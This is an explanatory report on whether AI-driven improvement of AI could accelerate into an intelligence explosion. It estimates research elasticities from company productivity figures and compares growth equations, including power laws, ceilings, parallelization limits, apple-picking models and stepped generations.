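### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To use existing data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments combine into one research input, R. The test for self-sustaining acceleration can then be written as a product of three numbers:

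r × (elasticity of research input to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

Here r is the returns to research, λ/β. In the simpler loop that gave p = 1 + λ − β, a 1% rise in efficiency produced 1% more AI labour, so the last two numbers multiplied to 1 and only r mattered. Now those two numbers have to be measured.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that doubling software efficiency would have the same effect as doubling the computing power. The test becomes

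1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

One extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

The choice of capability scale matters less here than for an exponent fitted to capability itself. If Epoch AI had made each point half as large, a doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would add half as much research, so the product would be the same.

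Nobody has measured x directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from Anthropic's experience since February 2025, when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work as a programming agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this is

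ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The three numbers then multiply to 0.56, well short of 1. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, the gain would have had to be about 12-fold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high because staff were judging their own productivity. VibeCodeHQ describes the source as a poll of 130 Anthropic staff in March 2026, whose median estimate was about four times as much output. According to TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*, the company believes the real gain is somewhat smaller. Even an accurate estimate of staff output would overstate the gain in research, which also depends on experiments. If the Cobb-Douglas function applies and labour has a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, a fourfold rise in labour multiplies research by only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

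But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. The average would still be 9%, but the recent elasticity would be 0.15 and the loop would already be at the threshold.

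The conclusion is just as sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If research input still triples each year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. But r could also be lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research input, input is more than tripling each year, which lowers r.

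A company's budget provides a second way to estimate x. Suppose that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running γ times 100% more copies of the AI. If the company divides its money well, x equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. An older study of the trade-off between training a model and running it implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. To reach an x of 0.15, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and with the lower γ even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments. This estimate therefore supports their view that the loop was below the threshold, and it does not rely on people's impressions of their own productivity.

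### Growth spurts

The total could also stay above 1 only briefly. AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts".

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total computing power to 55% of what it was. Even an infinite improvement would cut it only to 50%, so overall efficiency can never more than double. At the start, a 1% improvement in the AI-assisted process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. Progress on the AI-assisted process may still be accelerating, but it hardly affects overall efficiency.

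AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms, provides a real example. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve improved a basic program for multiplying matrices on Google's chips by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. Each 1% improvement in the program therefore sped up training by only about 0.05%.

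Spurts can also end because an algorithm is already close to its best possible form. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. AI should help most where it can check its own results with little compute, as when it makes a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design takes much more compute. However, some of the easily checked work has little room for improvement.

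METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model gives some evidence of how quickly AI runs out of easy improvements. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, with agents quickly taking the fruit they can reach. The test covers one small optimisation problem, and better agents may find further improvements, so the result is stronger evidence about the agents of mid-2026 than about a permanent limit.

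### When only some abilities accelerate

The feedback loop depends on how good AI is at improving AI, not on how good it is at medicine, management or most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capability, which helps to improve algorithms and so feeds back into the loop, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output but doesn't feed back into the loop in this version of the model.

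Software efficiency could then accelerate while broad capability slowed down. Suppose p is 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 15%. Suppose also that the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency falls by 19% with each doubling. The growth rate of broad capability is this elasticity times the growth rate of efficiency, so it falls by about 7% per doubling. Economists call the change in an elasticity a superelasticity. Here it is −0.3, and adding it to p gives 0.9, which is below 1.

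This could happen if larger training runs were enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but other abilities required data that nobody had collected. AI would probably improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including programming and much of mathematics. It might improve more slowly at judging which research to pursue or learning quickly in an unfamiliar setting. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might not stay narrow, because an AI used only to raise benchmark scores could discover a much better way for machines to learn from few examples.

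A shortage of chips could also break the link between efficiency and capability. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability in proportion until A reaches T. After that, they add nothing until the company buys more chips, even if AI researchers keep producing them faster and faster.

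The evidence that many past innovations worked best at large scale also has a more optimistic explanation. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit growing computing power because their computing power was growing, and with a fixed stock of chips they would look for different ones. Economists call this directed technical change. To some extent, academic laboratories already look for algorithms that work with limited computing power, because they can't afford large training runs.

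### More than one thing can grow

The analysis so far has considered only improvements in software. In their 2026 study of explosive growth, Davidson and colleagues model several research sectors, where progress in one can speed up research in the others. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Because several quantities grow at once, a matrix, or table, of elasticities replaces the single exponent.

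An example with made-up numbers has two sectors, software and chips:

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Speed of chip progress | +0.3% | +0.8% |

If chips never improved, software would follow a power law with an exponent of 0.8, and its percentage growth rate would fall over time. The same is true of chips without better software. But when both improve by 1%, the speed of each rises by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%. If the two start at the same level and speed, both follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1. With k and the starting levels all equal to 1, they reach a singularity at time 10, when software on its own would have improved 243-fold.

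The 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and growth accelerates when it is above 1. In a symmetrical table it is the sum of a row. Other tables generally need a longer calculation, but two sectors that would each slow down alone will accelerate together if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the amounts by which each sector's elasticity with respect to itself falls short of 1. Here 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pair accelerates. If better software raised the speed of chip progress by 0.1% instead of 0.3%, the product of the cross-effects would be 0.03. The largest eigenvalue would then be 0.97, and the acceleration would disappear although three of the four elasticities were unchanged.

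A study of software alone can therefore find returns too low for an explosion and still miss one that depends on several sectors. Davidson and colleagues simulate such a case, in which full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress but assume full automation, so the six years are not a forecast from today. The result holds even when some inputs are scarce, as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition is similar, and the evidence on whether AI meets it is mixed.

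The economic loop can also operate inside one company, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens. They add the contributions of the software loop and the economic loops and compare the sum with 1, assuming that chips and data accumulate in proportion to the budget. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops have to contribute the other 0.44. If that contribution came through training chips alone, each ECI point would have to raise the company's budget by about 7%, which would roughly triple the budget over 16 points.

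Revenue has grown faster than that. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, and that OpenAI's tripled in the year to August 2026. This does not show that we are far past the threshold, because much of the revenue came from businesses adopting AI they could have used earlier, and the companies' budgets still come mostly from investors. The companies also compete for the same chips, which would become more expensive if all their budgets tripled. Still, the 7% is low enough that an estimate for software alone could be a poor guide to whether AI progress as a whole accelerates. Such an acceleration would not be a software intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips would be growing too.

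### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic has published figures that bear on the missing elasticity. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Anthropic's August Risk Report gives a much lower figure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company considered its AI research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it.

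The same calculation gives very different results for different figures. The table divides every gain by 16 ECI points, although the figures don't cover exactly the same period.

| Anthropic's measure | Gain | Gain per ECI point | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8-fold | 13% | 1.2 |
| Staff members' own estimate of output | 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 |
| Speed of AI research | less than 2-fold | below 4.3% | above 3.6 |

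The last row is the most relevant because the elasticity concerns research as a whole, not any one activity within it. It is also the furthest from the threshold. An r above 3.6 is at the top of the published estimates for software. A recent rise in the elasticity could still narrow the gap, as in the example with two sets of eight points.

There are signs of such a rise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, in which Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led had also risen steeply, to 26% by August. Converting either trend into an elasticity requires knowing how much more research the company completed as a result. The gain might be small if people then spent their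 time waiting for experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring AI labour itself. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, 250 working days would cost about $150,000, which suggests that AI could quickly become a large part of a research budget.

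But agent time is a poor measure of how much research gets done. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

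Google DeepMind tried to measure the overall effect and reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), summarises Google DeepMind's safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's working code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. The share of code submissions delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The report drew on interviews with 12 senior managers and specialists and on an internal index of 92 tests.

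That index had been rising by 0.118 points a month since April, 30% faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. A real change of that size could easily go undetected in a few months of noisy data, so the result is better evidence against a large speed-up than against a modest one. Argon itself scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

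Six weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, he attributed the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities to self-improvement (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, that much of the improvement came from investments made six or seven months earlier and that there had been no great sudden change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had been more cautious in October, saying that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*).

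Kavukcuoglu's account doesn't strictly contradict the October report. AI can contribute to every new model without increasing the rate of progress, and its effect may have grown after September. But the interview included no measurement to compare with the index, and Google had a commercial reason to present its models as improving themselves. Until the company publishes later data, the October result is the better evidence.

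### The figures companies could publish

The calibration relies on data from outside the companies, and some of it dates from 2024. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three main kinds of information:

- the growth rate of software efficiency, with the training compute of models released since 2024 and measurements of efficiency at several scales;
- total research spending each year, divided between staff, data, experiments and the cost of running AI for research, with an index of how the prices of these inputs have changed;
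- direct evidence of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced and its performance on real training problems.

They would also like staff numbers broken down by seniority and by whether people are researchers or engineers, because a company's total headcount includes many people who do neither job. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose an overlapping list, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work.

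A randomised trial would be the most useful evidence for the missing elasticity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much research each group completed. If the models were five ECI points apart, the threshold of 0.15 would mean that teams with the newer model did about 2.2 times as much, while the 9% estimate would mean about 1.5 times as much. A trial of reasonable size could detect this difference, unlike many of the others that separate acceleration from slowdown. The trial would have to run long enough to include the experiments and decisions that follow the coding, since a test of coding speed alone would overstate the effect.

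## Which other growth equations could replace a constant exponent?

Measuring elasticities one by one shows how strong the feedback is today. A forecast also needs a rule for how the feedback will change as AI improves, and the power law's rule is that it never changes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord drops that rule and starts from a more general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f can be any function that maps the level of AI technology to a speed of progress. Each level still has an elasticity, or local exponent, but it can differ between levels.

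### How long does it take to reach infinity?

At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time that A needs to become infinite:

t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A has a singularity at t\*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The singularity also requires f to stay positive at every level from A₀ upwards, because growth stops at any level where f is zero.

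For the power law kA^p, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1, so all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. This isn't true of every equation. Take

dA/dt = A log A

with natural logarithms. Writing u for log A turns the integral into ∫ du/u, which is log u. The time needed to get from A₀ to A is therefore log(log A) − log(log A₀), which increases extremely slowly but has no upper limit. The growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so A overtakes every exponential, yet A is finite on every date. If A starts at e (about 2.7), it has roughly 100 digits at time 5.4, 1,000 digits at time 7.7 and 10,000 digits at time 10.

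Squaring the logarithm makes A infinite in finite time. For a growth rate of A(log A)², the time this takes is ∫ du/u², where u = log A, and the integral equals 1/log A₀. From the same starting level, where log A₀ = 1, A becomes infinite at time 1.

| Speed of progress, f(A) | How A grows, roughly | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A log A × log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
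| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t\*−t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t\*−t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t\*−t) | Yes |

Under the last equation, A becomes infinite in finite time but stays small until just before then. If A starts at 0 and the singularity comes at time 1, A is still only about 14 when a millionth of a unit of time remains.

A log A growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes more productive as the others' discoveries spread. Ord suggests that each researcher's contribution might be proportional to log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made a similar argument about networks in a discussion with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge. Kurzweil guessed that the value of a network to each of its n users is proportional to log n, which makes its total value proportional to n log n. He found exponents above 1 hard to justify, partly because they lead to infinite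 knowledge, which seemed impossible in a finite world.

Small changes in the exponent can change the outcome, however. If ideas get slightly harder to find, f(A) might be A^0.99 log A, and A would eventually grow more slowly than an exponential, whereas A^1.01 log A leads to a singularity. Ord concedes that growth between exponential and singular occurs only in a narrow range of continuous equations like these, though it becomes much more likely once each round of improvement takes time.

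### One exponent today, three different futures

The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, but data cover only the levels AI has already reached. The next table compares three equations that start with A = 1, a speed of 1 and a local exponent of 1.1.

| Time | A(1 + 0.1 log A) | A(1 + 0.05 log A)² | A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| 5 | 657 | 786 | 1,024 |
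| 9 | 2.2 million | 13 million | 10 billion |
| 10 | 29 million | 485 million | infinite |

The second equation reaches a singularity at time 20, and the first never does. Yet at time 3, after more than 30-fold growth, the highest of the three values is only 7% above the lowest. Somebody who measured an exponent of 1.1 at the start could forecast growth up to time 3 well with any of the three equations, but couldn't tell whether or when a singularity would follow.

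An exponent below 1 does not exclude a singularity either. Suppose that

dA/dt = A^0.9 + A²/1,000,000

where the second term might stand for a feedback loop that hardly matters yet. While A rises from 1 to 1,000, which takes about 10 units of time, the local exponent stays at 0.90. The second term then takes over, and A becomes infinite at about time 26.

Ord imagines a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This growth is faster than exponential but need not end in a singularity, although a reader used to power laws might expect one. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²). It would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and would never become infinite.

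The pattern of rising growth rates can also help test for a power law. If p is above 1, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls linearly over time, reaching zero at the singularity. Monthly rates might be 10%, 12.5%, 16.7%, 25% and 50%, with the singularity one month after the last. If the rate doubled from 10% to 20% in a month, a power law would reach infinity after one more month, so exact monthly rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would count against it. Real measurements of AI progress are rarely precise enough for this test.

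Ord still counts a local exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. The exponent's trend is also evidence, since an estimate of 1.1 would suggest a very different future if it had been 1.3 two years earlier than if it had been 0.9. But even a precise series of estimates can't show whether there will be a singularity without an assumption about levels that nobody has observed.

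### How people have chosen their equations

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) collects equations that researchers in economics, population studies and computer science have used over decades. Many of them lead to a singularity, because even slightly increasing returns are enough to produce one in most simple models.

Some authors chose equations that cannot produce a singularity. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen required that a plausible model never reach infinite knowledge at a finite date, nor imply that knowledge was zero at a finite date in the past. Within the power-law family, only exponential growth meets both requirements. Sandberg objects that an equation may describe a process well for a limited time without holding forever. Kurzweil's early model of accelerating technology avoided a singularity by letting computing resources grow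 at a steady exponential rate regardless of what people discovered. Sandberg points out that if knowledge made those resources grow faster, the model would again produce a singularity.

In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI enlarges the computer science community, and a larger community makes computing power double faster. If C is the size of the community compared with its size when human-level AI first appears, the equation is

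dC/dt = a(C² − 1)/2 + R

where R is the rate of spending on AI and a describes how much researchers speed up computing. As C becomes large, the squared term dominates and the local exponent approaches 2. With spending set to 1 and computing power initially doubling every four years, the singularity comes in between four and five years. Cutting spending to a tenth delays it to about 11 years, and cutting it to a hundredth delays it to a little over 21. Money changes the date but not the outcome, much as the stock of chips does in the simplest software model.

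A long record doesn't show which equation is right. Hanson found that three exponential eras fitted estimates of world output over two million years better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first era, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Within each era the local exponent is about 1, and almost all of the acceleration happens in the short transitions between eras, so measurements from within one era would not indicate that another jump was coming.

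The physicist Theodore Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same list of turning points in the history of life and technology. Modis fitted an S-shaped curve and placed the present about halfway up it, where growth begins to slow. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. Sandberg warns that people who expect a particular kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that have one. He also warns that we remember recent events better and find them more dramatic.

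### Growth with a ceiling

No power law with a positive k ever stops growing, so a ceiling needs a term of its own. The simplest example is the logistic equation, which multiplies exponential growth by the share of room that is left:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential at first, slows down as A rises and approaches zero near K. The same factor can limit a power law:

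dA/dt = kA^p(1 − A/K)

If p is 1.1, the local exponent is still 1.09 when A has reached 1% of the ceiling. It falls to 1 when A reaches 9% of the ceiling, which ends the acceleration. Data from below 1% would contain almost no sign of a ceiling.

In Davidson and Houlden's median case, where returns fall from the first day, acceleration ends after a little under two of the 11 orders of magnitude between the starting point and the ceiling. With the logistic factor and the same starting exponent and ceiling, it would continue for 9.7 orders of magnitude. How long acceleration lasts therefore depends on how progress slows on the way to the ceiling as well as on where the ceiling is.

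Ord lists several possible ceilings, some of which could be much lower than the greatest possible intelligence. Neural networks might be far less efficient than the best learning method. The available training data might lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. The first AI to enter the self-improvement loop might be too limited to improve much. Different intelligence explosions could therefore stop at different levels.

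Growth can level off for another reason, which is the cost of maintaining what already exists. Sandberg describes a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues that has the form

dA/dt = kA^p − mA

where A is the size of the city and m is the cost of upkeep. If p is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up everything the city produces, and growth stops. With k at 1, m at 0.5 and p at 0.9, this happens when A is 1,024. If p is above 1, production outgrows upkeep, so a city that starts large enough still heads for a singularity. Bettencourt and colleagues expect it to run short of resources first, unless innovations arrive at ever shorter intervals. For software, the corresponding cost would be the effort that goes into keeping an increasingly complex system working.

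### A limit on working in parallel

The Jones model oddly implies that a large enough team can make progress at any speed, even though crowding reduces what each extra researcher adds. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the counterexample of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

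Trammell's solution is to add a quantity called parallelization technology, which determines how much research input can be useful at one time. In its simplest form, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × min(R, P)^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research input and P is parallelization technology. Whichever is smaller limits progress. P can rise as technology improves. For example, a good simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once.

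Suppose that AI does all the research, so R grows in proportion to A, and that P grows as A^θ. While research input is scarce, the growth exponent is the usual 1 + λ − β. Once there are more AI researchers than the laboratory can coordinate, it becomes 1 + λθ − β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, there are three cases:

- If θ is 1 or more, parallelization keeps up and the exponent stays at 1.2. Each doubling takes 13% less time than the last.
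- If θ is 0.8, the exponent falls to 1.06. There is still an explosion, but each doubling takes only 4% less time.
- If θ is about 0.71, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. Automation may have made it faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating. Below that value, the growth rate falls.

Past estimates of r remain useful because an r below 1 still rules out an explosion in this model. If r is above 1, whether an explosion occurs also depends on θ. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, the historical record contains little information about θ.

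Two features of AI research suggest such a limit. Some computations can't start until earlier ones finish, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Researchers must also coordinate their work. Instant sharing between copies of one AI could raise P a great deal at the moment of automation, but the copies' similar biases would limit it. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

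Nobody has measured θ. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the limit moves. A fixed, short period would also help separate crowding from the rising difficulty of research, which historical data can't do. The main weakness is that a well-defined problem may be much easier to divide than research on a new kind of model.

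### Improvements within reach

All these equations use a single number, A, to describe the state of technology. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that one number is not enough, because it matters which improvements people and AI have already found. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, where people can reach every apple but AI can reach only those below a certain height.

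Let q be the share of apples within AI's reach, x the spending on human researchers and y the spending on AI agents. People find apples at a rate u per unit of spending, and agents find the ones they can reach at a rate v. The share of apples left on the tree is

q e^(−ux−vy) + (1−q) e^(−ux)

The first term represents the low apples, which both AI and people can pick, and the second represents the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose u = 1, and AI can reach 60% of the apples and finds them five times as fast as people do for the same money.

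| Spending | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% |

AI is ahead at first, but people catch up at 0.9, and further spending on AI alone achieves almost nothing. The cheapest plan is to spend about 0.36 on agents and the rest on people. Progress jumps when the agents arrive and then returns to its earlier pace, until a new model with a longer reach brings another jump.

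Cunningham and Shetty see this pattern on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents progress faster than human experts at first but level off sooner. They also cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Over two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to a program for training a small language model and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand. He described them as real improvements but not groundbreaking research. In the public contest to train a small model quickly, a new optimiser devised by people cut training time by 21%, while two improvements credited to AI each saved about 1%.

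This evidence dates from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and later AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. The model allows AI's reach to grow, so these results don't refute it, but any estimate of that reach quickly goes out of date.

To model self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty assume that each AI generation picks every apple it can reach, and that the total harvest determines the next generation's reach. The process sustains itself if one extra unit of reach exposes enough new apples to raise the next generation's reach by more than one unit. This depends on how densely the remaining apples grow at that height. Suppose AI enters a sparse part of the tree, where each rise in reach is three quarters of the one before. If the last rise was 0.1, all the later ones add up to 0.3. AI can cross a sparse stretch narrower than 0.3 and may accelerate again on the other side, but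 in a wider stretch it stalls until people pick more of the high apples.

### What would tell the equations apart?

The extra realism has a cost, because each new feature brings constants that somebody has to estimate.

| Form | Main assumption | Data that could separate it from a power law | Constants to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | The exponent never changes | – | 2 |
| A log A, with an adjustable unit for A | Each doubling of A adds the same amount to the growth rate | Precise growth rates over many doublings | 2 |
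| Power law with a logistic ceiling | Room for improvement runs out | A falling local exponent, visible mainly near the ceiling | 3 |
| Parallelization limit | Only so many researchers can be useful at once | Progress by agent teams of different sizes in a fixed time | 4 |
| Apple-picking, with self-improvement | AI can find only some improvements | Gains by agents from different starting points | 3, plus the distribution of apples |

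For most kinds of software, we have only a single average growth rate, which can't determine even two constants. Fitting three or four constants to it would make the forecast more flexible without adding any evidence. The two limits on research are easier to investigate than a ceiling or a logarithm because they imply different results for experiments that a laboratory could run now.

A simple test of the apple-picking model would be to have the same AI agent work on two equally efficient versions of a program, one improved only by people and the other partly by AI agents. If further improvement depends only on current efficiency, the agent should improve both equally. If the apple-picking model is right, the agent should improve the human-only version more, because earlier agents have already taken many of the low apples from the other.

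## What changes when each round of improvement takes time?

A better AI system can speed up research only after someone has designed, trained and deployed it. Continuous growth equations leave out this delay. In dA/dt = f(A), every small gain immediately speeds up progress, so gains can compound infinitely many times in any period.

For some processes the delay is too short to matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume climbs in steps that listeners hardly notice. In AI research a step can last months or years. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, a term used in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

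### Growth in separate steps

Let T be the generation time and Aₙ the level of technology after n rounds. If the AI in use at the start of a round does the research until the round ends, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + T × f(Aₙ)

The next table applies this to the power law with p = 1.1, with k and the starting level both equal to 1.

| Time | Continuous growth | Rounds of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2 |
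| 5 | 1,024 | 47 |
| 9 | 10 billion | about 2,500 |
| 10 | infinite | about 7,900 |
| 20 | – | about 470 billion |

The stepped version still eventually outgrows every exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Whatever the growth rule f, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If f(A) is A², for instance, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. Continuous equations rarely produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but with a fixed generation time, such growth never reaches one.

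### When can shrinking rounds end in a singularity?

Better AI might also shorten the rounds. Ord proves that A then has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains in A add up to an infinite total.

The first condition ensures that infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and the second ensures that those rounds raise A above every finite level. Both conditions are required, no matter how easily one of them is met.

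Rounds of 1 day, 1/2 day, 1/3 day and so on fail the first condition, because their sum grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 days instead of 1/n, the sum is about 101 days.

Ord pairs the two series with different growth rules. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n days and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 days and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity. Yet if both start with A at 1, A reaches a 620-digit number in just over two days in the first loop, but is only about 460 in the second one day before the singularity. Whether a loop has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much progress it makes beforehand.

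### Two years, one year, six months

The classic argument for shrinking rounds goes back to the continuous model of a growing AI research community that Solomonoff set out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the idea to that essay and quotes a simpler version in rounds, which Yudkowsky published in 1996. Doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work. AI researchers running at human speed finish the first doubling in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. In years, the total is

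2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Both of Ord's conditions hold, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce a singularity. He began by assuming that each discovery multiplies computer speed, as when a better algorithm runs on a better chip, but soon judged this too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential, but if it is proportional to the square of knowledge, there is a singularity. Similarly, if the nth round of improvement takes 2/n years, the total time has no limit, but if it takes 2/n² years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years.

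Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) narrowed the gap between the two cases. In Ord's restatement, for a singularity to occur, the nth generation of machines must be faster than the first by a factor that grows slightly faster than n × log n × log(log n) and so on. This is the same boundary as in the blow-up condition.

The original series changes if no round can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test the new machines. The first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one.

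| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years, compared with the start | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – |
| One week | 256 times | about 10^18 times |
| One month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| Three months | 32 times | 512 times |

Any minimum round length, however short, removes the singularity, because infinitely many rounds of at least that length take forever. In this example, growth becomes exponential once the rounds reach their minimum length, with one doubling per round.

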